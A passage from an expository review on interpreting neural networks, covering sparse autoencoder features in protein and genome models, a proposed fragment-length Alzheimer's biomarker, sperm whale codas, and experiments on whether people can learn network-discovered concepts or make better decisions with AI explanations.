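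Simon and Zou tested the descriptions by having Claude use them to predict how strongly each feature would respond to other proteins. The median correlation between the predicted and real values was 0.72, so the descriptions capture much of where the features are active. But Claude again had database information about the proteins, so a description could succeed by linking a feature to facts already on record. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) makes the broader criticism that a description based on activations covers only the contexts in which a feature appears, not what changes in the network when someone suppresses the feature.

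### From a concept to an experiment

If neither recognition nor a plausible name is enough, researchers need another way to decide which concepts to believe. The procedure has four steps:

1. **Find the concept.** Researchers extract features from the network and keep those that reappear when they repeat the extraction. They can drop any that also turn up in a randomised network.
2. **Change it inside the network.** They strengthen or remove the concept and see whether the output changes, and whether it changes more than it would after an equally large change in a random direction.
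3. **Derive a prediction about the world.** They work out what they should observe if the concept tracks something real, and what they should observe if it is an artefact of the data.
4. **Test the prediction.** They use data that played no part in the discovery, or run a laboratory experiment.

The second step is necessary because a network can represent something without using it. The review *From conservation scores to language models* describes protein models in which up to 63% of the strongest attention links (connections through which the network combines information from different positions) join amino acids close together in the folded protein. Only 1.3% would do so by chance. The review notes that this correlation does not prove that the models use the protein's structure to make predictions.

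Simon and Zou tested some of their features by changing them inside the network. Collagen, a protein in skin and bone, has the amino acid glycine at every third position, and three of their features respond to this pattern. They gave the network a short sequence with one glycine and a hidden amino acid three places later. When they strengthened any of the three features at the visible glycine, the network gave a higher probability to glycine at the hidden position too. Features that respond to glycine in general affected only the position where the researchers changed them. The network had evidently learned the pattern and used it to predict the hidden amino acid.

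An intervention of this kind shows what the network does, but the network could be wrong about the world. The last two steps deal with this possibility. Suppose a concept seems to make a network predict that a compound will be stable. Even if nobody recognises the concept, a chemist could make pairs of otherwise similar compounds, only one of which scores high on the concept, and measure which lasts longer.

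One successful test is often not enough, because so many candidates are false. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 features track something real that nobody knows about. A test that detects 80% of real patterns and passes 5% of false ones by chance would pass 80 real patterns and 495 false ones, so only 14% of the successes would be real. After a second, independent test with the same error rates, 64 real patterns and about 25 false ones would remain, so 72% would be real. Researchers can reduce the problem by testing fewer features, but then they need a reason for choosing those features.

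### Sperm whale codas

Sperm whales communicate in codas, short sequences of clicks whose meaning nobody knows. Beguš, Leban and Gero (2023), in *Approaching an unknown communication system by latent space exploration and causal inference*, trained a generative network on unlabeled codas. Such a network turns a list of numbers, called latent variables, into a new sound. The researchers set one variable at a time to an extreme value and used methods inspired by causal inference to find which properties of the sound it controlled. If a variable controlled tempo, for example, extreme values should produce unusually fast or slow codas.

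They argue that the network uncovered rules for how codas are built, since it applied the rules in codas that were not in its training data. They say the result narrows the hypotheses worth considering, a modest claim that is probably right. Later work on sperm whales has explored the idea that codas contain patterns resembling vowels.

Nobody could judge whether the network had correctly identified what matters to whales, because there were no correct answers to compare its results with. The researchers' main reason for confidence was that the same kind of network had learned meaningful properties of human speech, where linguists know the answers. Testing a method on a known subject first is sensible, but a method that works for speech may not work for whale clicks.

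Acoustic measurements can show that recordings contain a pattern, including a vowel-like one, but not that whales notice it. For that, biologists would have to find that whales behave differently when they hear codas that differ only in the pattern, or that the pattern varies with what the whales are doing. The interventions on the network cover the second step of the procedure, and a claim about communication would still need the third and fourth.

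### Features of proteins and genomes

Biologists have many more known concepts to compare a network's features with. Simon and Zou extracted 10,240 features from each of the six layers of ESM-2, a network trained to predict missing amino acids in protein sequences. They compared the features with 433 concepts in Swiss-Prot, such as binding sites and structural motifs. In the best layer, 2,548 features matched a concept, while no layer had more than 46 original units that did.

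The number of matches depends on how the researchers count them. One feature responds to two amino acids in a type of protein region that is hundreds of amino acids long. It was never wrong in 45 test proteins, but it marked only 1.1% of the amino acids that carried the label. Simon and Zou therefore counted a region as found if the feature marked any part of it, which raised the feature's completeness score from 1.1% to 100%. This seems reasonable, since a feature can identify a region from a small part of it, but a biologist has to decide whether two amino acids are enough.

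They also repeated the extraction after shuffling the network's weights. The shuffled network yielded hundreds of features for individual amino acids, similar to the single-word features in random language models, but none that matched a Swiss-Prot concept. Comparing features with Swiss-Prot labels thus distinguished the trained network from the random one, probably because biologists had recorded the labels independently of the network. The explanation scores in Heap and colleagues' study had failed to distinguish trained from random networks.

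Fewer than a fifth of the features across all layers matched anything in Swiss-Prot. The others may be noise, distinctions too fine for the database, or biology that nobody has described. A missing label is only weak evidence of noise, because biologists have catalogued few of the patterns they expect to exist. According to *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model*, a leading database of short functional patterns contained only about 350 in 2025, because finding each one takes slow laboratory work.

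In a few cases, Simon and Zou could follow up on a feature that was active where Swiss-Prot had no label.

| What the feature suggested | What confirmed it |
|---|---|
| A protein contains a Nudix box, a known motif, that Swiss-Prot does not list | InterPro, another database, lists a Nudix motif in the protein |
| A protein contains a peptidase S1 domain that Swiss-Prot does not list | InterPro lists the domain in the protein |
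| Certain bacterial enzymes bind a sugar compound and magnesium at particular places | Nothing yet; Simon and Zou say this needs further work |

The two confirmed predictions concerned facts that biologists already knew and had recorded elsewhere. They show that a feature can be right when a database is incomplete. The prediction about the enzymes is closer to a discovery. Researchers could not settle it with any database, but they could with a laboratory experiment, such as changing the amino acids at the proposed sites and measuring whether the enzymes still bind.

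Evo 2, a much larger network trained on about 9 trillion letters of DNA, gave similar results. The preprint *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* reports that the network learned features for familiar categories without labels: boundaries between coding and non-coding stretches of genes, sites where proteins attach to DNA, and viral DNA inside bacterial genomes. *Nature* published *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026) about a year later. These matches are good evidence that the method can find real biology, and they make the unlabelled features worth investigating, but they do not confirm any one of those features.

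An unlabelled feature is easier to test when it comes from a network that predicts something measurable. *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* describes features linked to the temperature at which nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments, fall apart. Some features pointed to chemical bonds that biologists already knew were stabilising, and others to amino acids whose role nobody had described, which the researchers call candidates. Replacing one of these amino acids and heating the nanobody would show whether that amino acid affects its thermostability.

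### A possible blood test for Alzheimer's disease

The most ambitious claim concerns Alzheimer's disease. In *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* (2026), Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of neural networks, reports joint work with Prima Mente, which develops AI for neuroscience. Prima Mente had trained a network called Pleiades on fragments of DNA, including those that dying cells release into the blood. A classifier built on Pleiades could detect Alzheimer's from a blood sample, and the researchers wanted to know how.

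The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the last layer of Pleiades, then estimated how much each feature affected the Alzheimer's diagnosis. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine were strongly correlated with the length of the DNA fragments. The researchers had expected methylation, a chemical marking of DNA, to matter most, because earlier research had linked it to the disease. Cancer researchers already used fragment length for early detection, but its connection with Alzheimer's was new.

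This familiarity made the hypothesis easy to test without the network. The researchers calculated seven measures of fragment length in each of 354 regions of the genome, which gave 2,478 candidate predictors. They kept the 11 that were most consistently useful across resampled versions of data from 81 people. They then combined these in a simple statistical model and tested it on 25 people from another group of patients and controls.

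| Information used by the simple model | Score on the 25 people | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56 to 0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29 to 0.79 |
| Estimated cell types | 0.54 | 0.31 to 0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66 to 0.97 |

The score is the probability that the model ranks a random patient above a random person without the disease, so guessing would again score 0.5. If 12 of the 25 people had Alzheimer's, they would form 156 pairs with the other 13, and a score of 0.78 would mean that the patient ranked higher in about 122 of those pairs. The interval for fragment length is entirely above 0.5, so the signal is probably real in this group. But that interval overlaps widely with the one for methylation, so it is much less certain that fragment length generalises better.

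The researchers' final model scored 0.51 on people with Parkinson's disease. This suggests that the signal is not a general sign of brain disease, though the result comes from a different dataset.

Doctors' diagnoses made these tests possible by determining who counted as a patient, but they could not show why fragment length predicts the disease. Goodfire acknowledges that the link might reflect the biology of Alzheimer's or a confounding factor, such as how clinics collected the data. Testing the link in people from another cohort reduces the risk of confounding, since a quirk of one clinic is unlikely to recur elsewhere, but it does not rule out a difference between patients and controls that both cohorts share.

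The second cohort was an independent group of patients, but Goodfire and Prima Mente ran the test on it themselves. They report that validation in larger cohorts is under way. The trade publication GEN reported that Pleiades detected early-stage Alzheimer's and Parkinson's with 89% success, but that figure measures the performance of the whole network, not the role of fragment length. On its page *Life Sciences*, Goodfire calls the result "the first major finding in the natural sciences" to come from reverse-engineering this kind of model. It is better described as a promising hypothesis that has passed one test on 25 people.

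### Whether the need for expertise has only moved

All three cases involved specialists. Beguš is a linguist, and Gero is a biologist who studies sperm whales. In *Evo 2: One Year Later*, the Arc Institute, the research organisation behind Evo 2, lists scientists from several universities as team members. According to Goodfire, Prima Mente runs its own laboratory and clinical trials. A critic could say that these teams replaced the expert who recognises a concept with one who knows which test to run, and that people without expertise are no better off.

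There is a lot of truth in this. The Alzheimer's team knew that 167 letters is the length of DNA that wraps around one protein spool in a cell, plus the piece that links it to the next spool. This helped them see that Pleiades might be tracking something biological. They also knew to match patients and controls by age and sex in the training data, because a difference in either could have produced a false signal. The nanobody researchers write that working out what individual features mean "still heavily relies on manual expert analysis".

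Testing a concept requires different expertise from recognising one, and more people have it. A chemist can measure the stability of an untested compound without knowing what makes such compounds stable. A statistician can design a trial with concealed diagnoses for a disease whose cause nobody knows. Some tests can also teach experts to recognise something new, as when clinicians learned to see features in retinal images and tumours that networks had found first. A domain without experts can therefore still have people who are competent to test a concept, provided they can measure the outcome.

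Deciding what to test is harder to do without expertise. Without interpreting a feature, a researcher could still check whether its score predicts the outcome on new data. That would validate another predictor, which may be useful but adds little to testing the network's own answers. The Alzheimer's team learned more because they could tell that the features tracked fragment length, which they could then measure without the network and compare with other explanations. If the nine features had tracked something with no familiar measurement, the team would have had to work out what it was before they could measure it and make that comparison.

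The procedure also offers little to an untrained user who needs advice on one case. A patient can't run a clinical trial before deciding whether to trust a scan, and has to rely on tests that others have done. Research teams have more time, but they still need an outcome they can observe. Chemists can wait for a compound to decay, and doctors can follow patients for years, but a biologist who plays altered codas to sperm whales must first decide which reactions would count as understanding.

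## Can untrained people recognise and use discovered concepts?

Some people expect well-chosen examples to be enough to teach a person a discovered concept, while others expect this to work only for people who already know something about the subject. Several experiments bear on this question, but they define success differently, and a participant can succeed by one definition while failing by another.

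A concept might help a network tell two plant families apart by their leaf veins. Someone who has learned the concept might be able to sort new leaves by it, describe it, or use it to name the right family. A person can sort leaves correctly without being able to say what they share, or describe the veins perfectly without knowing which family has them. Many experiments measure a different ability, predicting the network's answer, which gives the right family only when the network is right.

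### Predicting a network's answers about leaves

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, recruited 1,150 people online to test whether explanations help people predict a network's answers. After screening, 723 participants remained in the three main experiments, about 240 in each. Participants studied five images and the network's answers to them, then predicted its answers to seven new images with no explanation shown. They did this three times and could look back at the images they had studied while making their predictions.

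For one task, the researchers picked two plant families whose leaves people can't tell apart by shape. Participants had to notice finer details, such as the leaf's veins or edge. The researchers did not expect them to know any botany. In a second task, a network told wolves from huskies by the background. In a third, a network often confused red foxes with kit foxes. Half of the answers shown in these last two tasks were wrong, so participants could not do well just by recognising the animal.

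One group of about 30 people in each task saw only the images and the network's answers. Six other groups also saw heatmaps, each from a different method. A control group saw heatmaps that marked whatever stands out to the eye, regardless of what the network used. Heatmaps are not concept explanations, but Fel and colleagues later ran the same test with concepts from CRAFT, their own method, and from ACE. The table shows the percentage of new images on which participants correctly predicted the network's answer, averaged over the three cycles.

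| What participants saw in training | Leaves | Wolves and huskies | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images and answers only | 75.2 | 61.6 | 59.9 |
| Uninformative heatmaps | 76.7 | 58.6 | 56.1 |
| Heatmaps from SmoothGrad, the most useful method overall | 85.0 | 74.0 | 55.6 |
| Concepts from ACE | 78.6 | 71.0 | 47.0 |
| Concepts from CRAFT, examples only | 84.6 | 84.8 | 52.8 |
| Concepts from CRAFT, with their location in each image | 86.1 | 94.5 | 52.2 |

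People who saw CRAFT's concepts and their location scored 11 points higher on the leaves than people who saw no explanation. This supports the optimists, because laypeople learned something from concepts in a subject they had probably never studied. However, SmoothGrad's heatmaps, which show only where to look, worked about as well. With 30 people in a group and 21 answers each, the 1-point difference between the two methods is about 7 answers out of 630, which could easily be chance. ACE's concepts added only 3 points, little more than the uninformative heatmaps did.

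The benefit on leaves also shrank with practice. The CRAFT group scored 86% after the first five images and stayed at about that level, while the group without explanations rose from 70% to 77% and then 79%. The gap narrowed from 16 points to 7. Each score is based on only about 210 answers, so the trend is uncertain, but it suggests that part of the concepts' benefit was to save people time working out the pattern from labelled leaves.

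Concepts helped more when the pattern was familiar. The wolf network relied on backgrounds such as snow and grass, and CRAFT's concepts closed 86% of the gap between the unaided score and a perfect one, compared with 44% on the leaves. Participants already knew what snow looks like, so they only had to realise that it mattered.

The scores for the group without explanations are identical in the two papers, so Fel and colleagues evidently reused the earlier results instead of testing a new group alongside their own. This weakens the comparison, because differences between the two sets of participants could account for part of the gain.

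The scores don't measure how many leaves participants would have assigned to the correct family. If the network were right 90% of the time and participants' mistakes in predicting its answers were unrelated to its own mistakes, the CRAFT group would name the right family in about 79% of cases and the group without explanations in about 70%. The scores also don't measure whether participants could have described what they were looking for.

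None of the explanations gave people a real advantage on the fox task, and the concepts may have made them do worse. People shown CRAFT's concepts scored 7 or 8 points lower than people shown no explanation, and people shown ACE's scored 13 points lower. Colin and colleagues had suggested that heatmaps failed on this task because the two foxes look so similar. Knowing that a network uses the ears doesn't help much without also knowing which ear shape it associates with which fox.

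Concept explanations were meant to supply this kind of detail, so their failure suggests that missing detail was not the only problem. Participants may have been unable to see the relevant difference even in the examples, or the concepts may not have captured what caused the network's mistakes. More faithful explanations might not have helped, since Colin and colleagues found that some of the heatmap methods that were most faithful by the usual measure were among the least useful to people.

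### Teaching people to tell images apart

In *Teaching Categories to Human Learners with Visual Explanations*, Mac Aodha, Su and colleagues (2018) scored people's answers against the correct ones rather than against a network's. Online participants learned to identify five butterfly species, three handwritten Chinese characters, or the condition of a retina from a scan. The scans showed a normal retina, swelling at its centre (macular oedema) or fluid beneath it. Participants labelled 20 images one at a time and saw the correct label after each. They then labelled 20 new images without feedback.

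Some participants also saw a heatmap after each answer during the teaching phase. It came from a network trained on the correct labels and marked the parts of the image that supported the correct label. Some methods picked the teaching images at random, while others used an algorithm that models the learner as someone who holds one rule at a time and drops it when an image contradicts it. The algorithm picks the images after which such a learner should make the fewest errors.

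| Teaching method | Butterflies | Retinal scans | Chinese characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random images, labels only | 65.2% | 51.1% | 47.1% |
| Random images, labels and heatmaps | 67.3% | 62.6% | 58.9% |
| Selected images, labels only | 65.0% | 64.6% | 51.9% |
| Selected images, labels and heatmaps | 68.3% | 72.4% | 46.4% |
| Guessing | 20% | 33% | 33% |

The first two rows best isolate the effect of the heatmaps, because both groups saw random images. The third and fourth rows used different images, because the algorithm in the fourth also favoured typical images and easy heatmaps. Heatmaps added about 12 points on the retinal scans and the characters. They added 2 points on the butterflies, which could be due to chance with groups of about 40 people.

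Explanations helped with retinal scans, probably the least familiar material, but made little difference with butterflies. This is the opposite of the result with wolves and leaves. The reason may be that the scans all show the same part of the eye from the same angle, while the butterflies appear in many positions and settings. A lack of prior knowledge seems to be less of an obstacle when the pattern always appears in the same place and form.

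The choice of images also mattered. On the retinal scans, people did slightly better with well-selected images and only labels than with random images and heatmaps, which fits the optimists' emphasis on good examples. Those who saw both selected images and heatmaps reached 72%, but they still tended to confuse macular oedema, a leading cause of vision loss in people with diabetes, with a normal retina. That would be a serious mistake in a clinic.

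The algorithm failed on the Chinese characters. Its fourth teaching image was an unusual version of the same character as the third, and most participants got it wrong. Mac Aodha and colleagues suspected that the algorithm had relied too much on the network's measure of which images look alike. They asked 51 people who did not know the correct labels to group the characters by appearance, and used these groupings instead of that measure. They also judged the quality of the heatmaps by hand. The algorithm had scored heatmaps by how sharply they separated highlighted areas from the rest, but a sharp heatmap can still highlight something that makes no sense to the viewer.

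With both changes, participants scored 65.4%, the best result for the characters. It isn't clear which change mattered more. But the episode shows that the examples that score highest inside a network can mislead people, which is a concern for any method that picks prototypes by those scores.

The lessons also depended heavily on experts. Retina specialists had labelled the scans, and the network used for the heatmaps was trained on those labels. The researchers removed teaching images that their best classifier got wrong. The participants therefore learned some of what the specialists already knew, with a machine's help. The experiment is good evidence that untrained people can learn an unfamiliar visual distinction from 20 examples, but it didn't test whether they could learn one that the specialists had missed.

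### Patterns that doctors had not noticed

For example, networks can predict a person's sex from a photograph of the back of the eye, although clinicians know of no distinct features that separate men's eyes from women's. In *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, clinicians trained a network on 84,743 photographs without writing any code. The network predicted sex correctly for 79% of 252 photographs from a separate eye centre.

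Identifying a patient's sex from a photograph is a convenient test case for discovered concepts, because the correct answer is in the medical records even though experts can't explain what in the photograph indicates it. Someone who had learned the concept could show it by identifying the sex of patients from new photographs.

Finding out what to teach people is hard. The clinicians' network was right for 85% of healthy eyes but only 69% of eyes with disease at the fovea, the small central area responsible for sharp vision. This suggests that the network relies on the fovea, but doesn't show which features it uses there. Yamashita and colleagues proposed factors that people could use to tell the photographs apart. Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020) noted in a letter about that work, *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, that nobody had yet replicated the original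 network's score of 0.97 (guessing gives 0.5). The clinicians' network reached 0.93, so the pattern is probably real. But the introduction to *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* still describes the specific features as elusive, even with heatmaps.

Researchers made more progress with a pattern in colon and rectal cancer. In *Interpretable survival prediction for colorectal cancer using deep learning*, Wulczyn, Steiner and colleagues (2021) trained a network to estimate from microscope slides how likely patients were to die of their cancer. They developed it on 3,652 cases and tested it on another 1,977. Information that doctors already record, such as the tumour's grade and how far it has spread, accounted for only 18% of the variation in the network's risk scores.

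The researchers used a second network, which measures how similar images are, to find out what else might be affecting the scores. They grouped small patches of the slides into 200 clusters and calculated how much of each cluster appeared on each patient's slides. The 200 clusters accounted for 73% to 80% of the variation in the risk scores, and ten of them accounted for about 60%. Because the clusters came from a different network, this is only indirect evidence that the first network uses the same patterns.

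Three pathologists then described sample patches from the ten clusters. One cluster contained out-of-focus regions, which are a flaw in the slides. The cluster most strongly associated with high risk showed small groups of tumour cells next to fat. Wulczyn and colleagues called it the tumour-adipose feature.

People succeeded with this concept in more ways than in any experiment with laypeople. The pathologists could describe it, and annotators identified it with 87.0% to 95.5% accuracy. On its own, the amount of the feature on a patient's slides predicted death from the cancer within five years with scores of 0.66 and 0.68 in the two test groups. The full network scored 0.70 and 0.69, and guessing would score 0.5.

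Those predictions relied on the clusters, not on a pathologist's judgement. But *Converging deep learning and human-observed tumor-adipocyte interaction as a biomarker* reports that later research confirmed that pathologists can learn to score the feature and that it helps predict patients' outcomes. The paper also links the feature to a marker that pathologists had found independently, in which tumour cells touch fat cells with no supporting tissue between them.

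Two separate lines of research led to much the same pattern, which makes it more likely that the pattern is real. But because pathologists had found a closely related pattern without the network's help, the result is weaker evidence that people can learn concepts far removed from their own. Pathologists recognise tumour cells and fat at a glance, so they only had to learn that it matters when the two are side by side. Someone who couldn't recognise a tumour cell would have more to learn. The concepts that the grandmasters learned from AlphaZero also seemed to combine familiar ideas in a new way.

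Pathologists also use a simpler version than the network's. *Direct tumour–adipocyte contact / Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Area (TAC/SARIFA)*, a review of the evidence on the human marker, explains that pathologists record the marker only as present or absent. With the network-derived feature, patients with widespread contact between tumour and fat were at higher risk than patients with a little contact. A yes-or-no judgement is quick and easy to reproduce, but it may discard some of what the network measured.

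The link seems fairly secure. In *Deep learning-based H&E-derived risk scores in colorectal cancer*, which covers more than 4,000 patients from four international cohorts, direct contact between tumour and fat was more common among patients whom networks had rated as high-risk. It is less clear whether recognising the feature would improve treatment. Doctors might use it to decide which patients with stage II cancer should have chemotherapy after surgery, since chemotherapy benefits only a small subset of them and can do considerable harm. But all the studies of the human marker in the review looked at past patients, and none could show that patients do better when their doctors know about it.

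### Judges who already knew the subject

Developers of newer methods have tried to make discovered concepts easier to understand, but they have mostly tested them on people who already knew what the images or texts were about. This makes it hard to tell whether the concepts themselves are clear or the participants are filling in the meaning.

In a separate experiment on CRAFT, Fel and colleagues compared 36 machine-learning experts with 37 laypeople. Participants had to find the one image crop in five that came from a different concept. The experts were right 70% of the time and the laypeople 61%, where guessing would give 20%. When CRAFT split the concepts into finer ones, the scores rose to 75% and 67%, though the increase was statistically significant only for the laypeople. The experts' advantage could reflect familiarity with the kinds of pattern that networks pick up. Because their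 expertise was in machine learning, the comparison doesn't measure how much knowledge of the subject helps.

In *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery*, Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues tried to improve on ACE by segmenting photographs more sensibly. Their method, HU-MCD, divides each image with the Segment Anything Model, a network trained on outlines that people drew or checked, and groups similar segments into concepts. The segments tend to be things that people regard as distinct, such as a wheel or a hand. For one species of frog, HU-MCD found human hands as a concept, presumably because people often hold the frogs in photographs.

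The researchers tested the method on 41 people recruited online, using familiar classes such as zebras, airliners and police vans. Participants saw a photograph with one region highlighted and decided which of five concepts the region belonged to. They also marked which concepts they recognised and described those in one or two words.

| Method | Correctly assigned regions | Concepts recognised | Similarity of different people's descriptions |
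|---|---|---|---|
| HU-MCD | 70.2% | 67.1% | 0.49 |
| ACE | 42.9% | 45.7% | 0.39 |
| MCD, the method that HU-MCD extends | 31.2% | 50.3% | 0.41 |

HU-MCD did best on every measure. Participants recognised slightly more of MCD's concepts than ACE's, but were less accurate at assigning regions to MCD's concepts. Grobrügge and colleagues attribute this to many of MCD's concepts for the same class looking alike. Someone may recognise "wing" in each of two concepts without being able to tell which of them a new wing belongs to. Asking people whether they understand a concept is therefore a poor test of whether they can apply it.

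The scores are probably somewhat too high for all three methods, because the researchers excluded anyone who assigned fewer than 20% of the regions correctly. They meant to remove people who were guessing, but they could also have removed people who tried and could not see the concepts. Participants never had to use the concepts to identify an object or predict the network's answer.

*Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) makes comprehensibility part of training. Its method, ECO-Concept, trains a text classifier that bases its answers on 20 concepts, below the limit of about 32 that Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend. Nobody defines the concepts in advance. After an initial round of training, the language model GPT-4o reads ten passages that score high on a concept and summarises what they have in common.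 A smaller language model uses the summary to mark the relevant words in other passages. Further training adjusts the classifier so that the words it associates with the concept match the marked ones more closely.

Language models thus provided the first assessment of what people would understand. Sun and colleagues checked this assessment by showing the summaries to 42 people, whose average agreement ratings ranged from 4.1 to 4.6 out of 5. But these people saw the summaries along with the examples, and agreeing with a summary is easier than coming up with one's own description.

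Participants also had to find the odd one out among four passages. They were right 70% to 90% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. They did best on film reviews and news reports, and worst on sentences from scientific papers, which were sorted by why the author cites another work. The citation task was probably the least familiar to most participants, which hints that prior knowledge matters, but the passages differed in other ways too.

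In a final test, 24 participants predicted the classifier's answers to 20 beer reviews and 20 news reports, first without explanations and then with them. Their accuracy rose from 81% to 98% on the reviews and from 71% to 87% on the news. Unlike the participants who learned about leaves, they could see the explanation while they answered, including how much each concept contributed to each possible answer. Colin and colleagues had avoided this because an explanation can reveal the answer without teaching anything about how the classifier works. Accuracy may also have risen because participants were reading the texts a second time.

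The larger problem for people without expert knowledge is that ECO-Concept's classifier gradually stops using concepts that GPT-4o cannot interpret, because further training pushes their activation towards zero. In the film-review task, GPT-4o is told to summarise a concept in no more than ten words. "Tumour cells next to fat" would fit, but a concept that nobody has put into words might well not. ECO-Concept classified texts about as accurately as ordinary networks, so it apparently lost little by discarding such concepts. However, people already do most of its tasks well, such as telling whether a review is favourable, so the useful concepts there are likely to be ones that people already have.

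## Do explanations improve joint decisions when people lack domain knowledge?

A person who can recognise a concept, or predict a network's answer, still has to decide whether to act on that answer. Sceptics expect explanations to help least with this decision when people know little about the subject, while optimists think well-chosen examples could supply some of the missing knowledge. Researchers can test both predictions by giving people a model's advice on cases with known answers, then comparing their decisions with and without explanations.

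Whether explanations improve joint decisions depends largely on what they are compared with. Adding an explanation to the model's answer can make people's decisions more accurate than showing the answer by itself, but still less accurate than the model alone. Bansal, Wu and colleagues point out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that earlier studies found gains from explanations only where the AI alone outperformed both the human and the best team. In that situation, anything that makes people agree with the AI more often will tend to raise their accuracy, even if they get no better at spotting its errors. To show that an explanation does more than increase agreement, researchers have to look separately at the cases where the model is wrong, or find complementary performance, where the team is more accurate than either the person or the model alone.

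### Familiar and unfamiliar subjects

*Are Explanations Helpful?* (Wang and Yin, 2021) compared two tasks that differed in how much people thought they knew about the subject. In one, 782 participants judged whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, and in the other, 561 judged whether the main trees in an area were spruce or fir. In a pilot study, 83% of people said reoffending was the subject they knew more about.

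Each participant worked through 32 cases, and the model was much more confident on some than on others. For each case, participants made a prediction, saw the model's prediction, and then gave a final answer. A control group saw no explanations, and each of the other participants saw one of four kinds.

| Explanation | What it tells the participant |
|---|---|
| Feature importance | How much each feature matters to the model |
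| Feature contribution | How far each feature pushed the prediction towards one answer or the other |
| Nearest neighbours | Which other cases resemble this one |
| Counterfactual | What would have to change for the model to give a different answer |

Wang and Yin judged the explanations by three standards: whether they helped people understand the model, notice when it was uncertain, and trust it when it was right and distrust it when it was wrong. *Are Explanations Helpful?* reports in its abstract that many of the explanations met none of these standards in the forest task. In the reoffending task, feature contributions met more of the standards than the other kinds of explanation did, while counterfactuals did not seem to improve people's trust.

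A longer journal version, *Effects of Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, reports three experiments with simpler and more complex models. Many explanations again met none of the standards on the unfamiliar subject. Feature contributions still did best on the familiar subject, even when the model was complex.

Sceptics would predict this result. If an explanation shows that an area's elevation pushed the model towards spruce, only someone who knows roughly where spruce grows can judge whether that makes sense. However, the pilot study asked people how much they thought they knew, and almost everybody has opinions about crime. The two tasks also differ in their features, models and kinds of error. The experiments therefore show that explanations helped people more when they felt familiar with the subject, but they do not establish that knowledge was the cause.

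### Easy and hard decisions

A decision can be hard because a person lacks knowledge or because the evidence is ambiguous. *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer* (Zhang, Buchner and colleagues, 2024) studied decisions with ambiguous evidence. In the study, 200 people read short biographies and decided whether each described a teacher, professor, physician, surgeon or psychologist. Everyone saw a model's answer, and 97 also saw highlights on the words that counted most for or against it.

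The researchers measured difficulty by how much people disagreed when they classified the biographies without the model. If a is the share of people who chose the most popular answer, the difficulty d is

d = 1 − (a − 0.2) / 0.8

The difficulty score is 0 if everyone agrees and 1 if the answers are spread evenly over the five professions. Zhang and colleagues focused on 14 biographies that the model got wrong, with scores from 0.1 to 0.66. About 92% of people agreed on an answer for the easiest of these, and about 47% did for the hardest. Each participant saw five of them mixed with 14 biographies that the model got right, so the model was right on 74% of the biographies each participant saw.

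People in both groups accepted the model's errors much more often as the biographies became harder. People with highlights accepted fewer errors than people without them on the easiest biographies, but this advantage shrank as difficulty rose, and on the hardest biographies they accepted slightly more. The shift was statistically significant for agreement with the model (p = 0.039) but not for accuracy (p = 0.118). When the researchers split the biographies into easy, medium and hard and compared each group with unaided decisions, the effect of the highlights was not significant at any level. The overall trend is therefore better supported than any claim about easy or hard decisions alone.

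Even on easy biographies, the model's wrong answers made people less accurate than they were without the model. The highlights reduced this harm but did not remove it. Zhang and colleagues explain this pattern using Fok and Weld's theory that explanations help when they let people check the answer. Someone who knows that a biography describes a surgeon can see that the model has relied on the wrong words, but someone who is unsure has nothing to compare the highlights with. If so, such explanations help most with decisions that people could have made alone. Zhang and colleagues suggest using them where people supervise large numbers of easy decisions, such as clear-cut cases in content moderation.

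The experiment is only indirect evidence about people without domain knowledge. All the participants had a university degree and knew what a surgeon does. Zhang and colleagues note that a task can be easy or hard regardless of how much a person knows about the domain. Their measure also counts a biography as easy if nearly everyone confidently picks the same wrong profession, a mistake untrained people might make often.

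The highlights, like Wang and Yin's feature importance and contributions, show which parts of a single case affected the model's prediction. Concept explanations can also show other cases, so these results may not carry over to them. For example, a participant who doesn't know where spruce grows learns nothing about trees from being told that elevation mattered, but might learn something from seeing ten other areas where the same concept was active.

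### Feature scores compared with similar cases

Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) compared the two kinds of explanation directly in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*. They recruited 26 people, most of whom had experience with machine learning. Half read profiles and judged whether the person described earned more than $50,000 a year. The other half read biographies and chose the person's profession from the same five options as in Zhang and colleagues' experiment.

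Participants first decided 16 cases alone. They then saw the same cases in a different order, with the model's answer and an explanation, and talked through their reasoning as they decided. For eight cases, the explanation scored or highlighted the features of the case. For the other eight, it showed the two most similar cases from the model's training data, with the model's answer and the true answer for each. The model was right on 10 of the 16 cases (62.5%), about as accurate as the participants were alone.

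The table combines the two tasks, using the counts in the researchers' breakdown of the decisions.

| What participants saw | Right when the model was right | Right when the model was wrong | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the model | 183 of 260 (70%) | 69 of 156 (44%) | 61% |
| Model's answer and feature scores | 114 of 130 (88%) | 16 of 78 (21%) | 63% |
| Model's answer and similar cases | 114 of 130 (88%) | 34 of 78 (44%) | 71% |

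When shown similar cases, participants did better than either they or the model did alone, which is called complementary performance. When shown feature scores, they improved on the cases the model got right but got worse by almost as much on the cases it got wrong. Similar cases also helped people benefit from the model's correct answers, and when the model was wrong, they did about as well as they had alone.

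Most of the difference between the explanations seems to come from letting participants see when the model had misjudged both of the similar cases. They could see this in 23 decisions. The model was also wrong on the case at hand in all 23, and participants got 20 of them right. When the model was wrong but had judged at least one of the similar cases correctly, participants got only 14 of 55 right.

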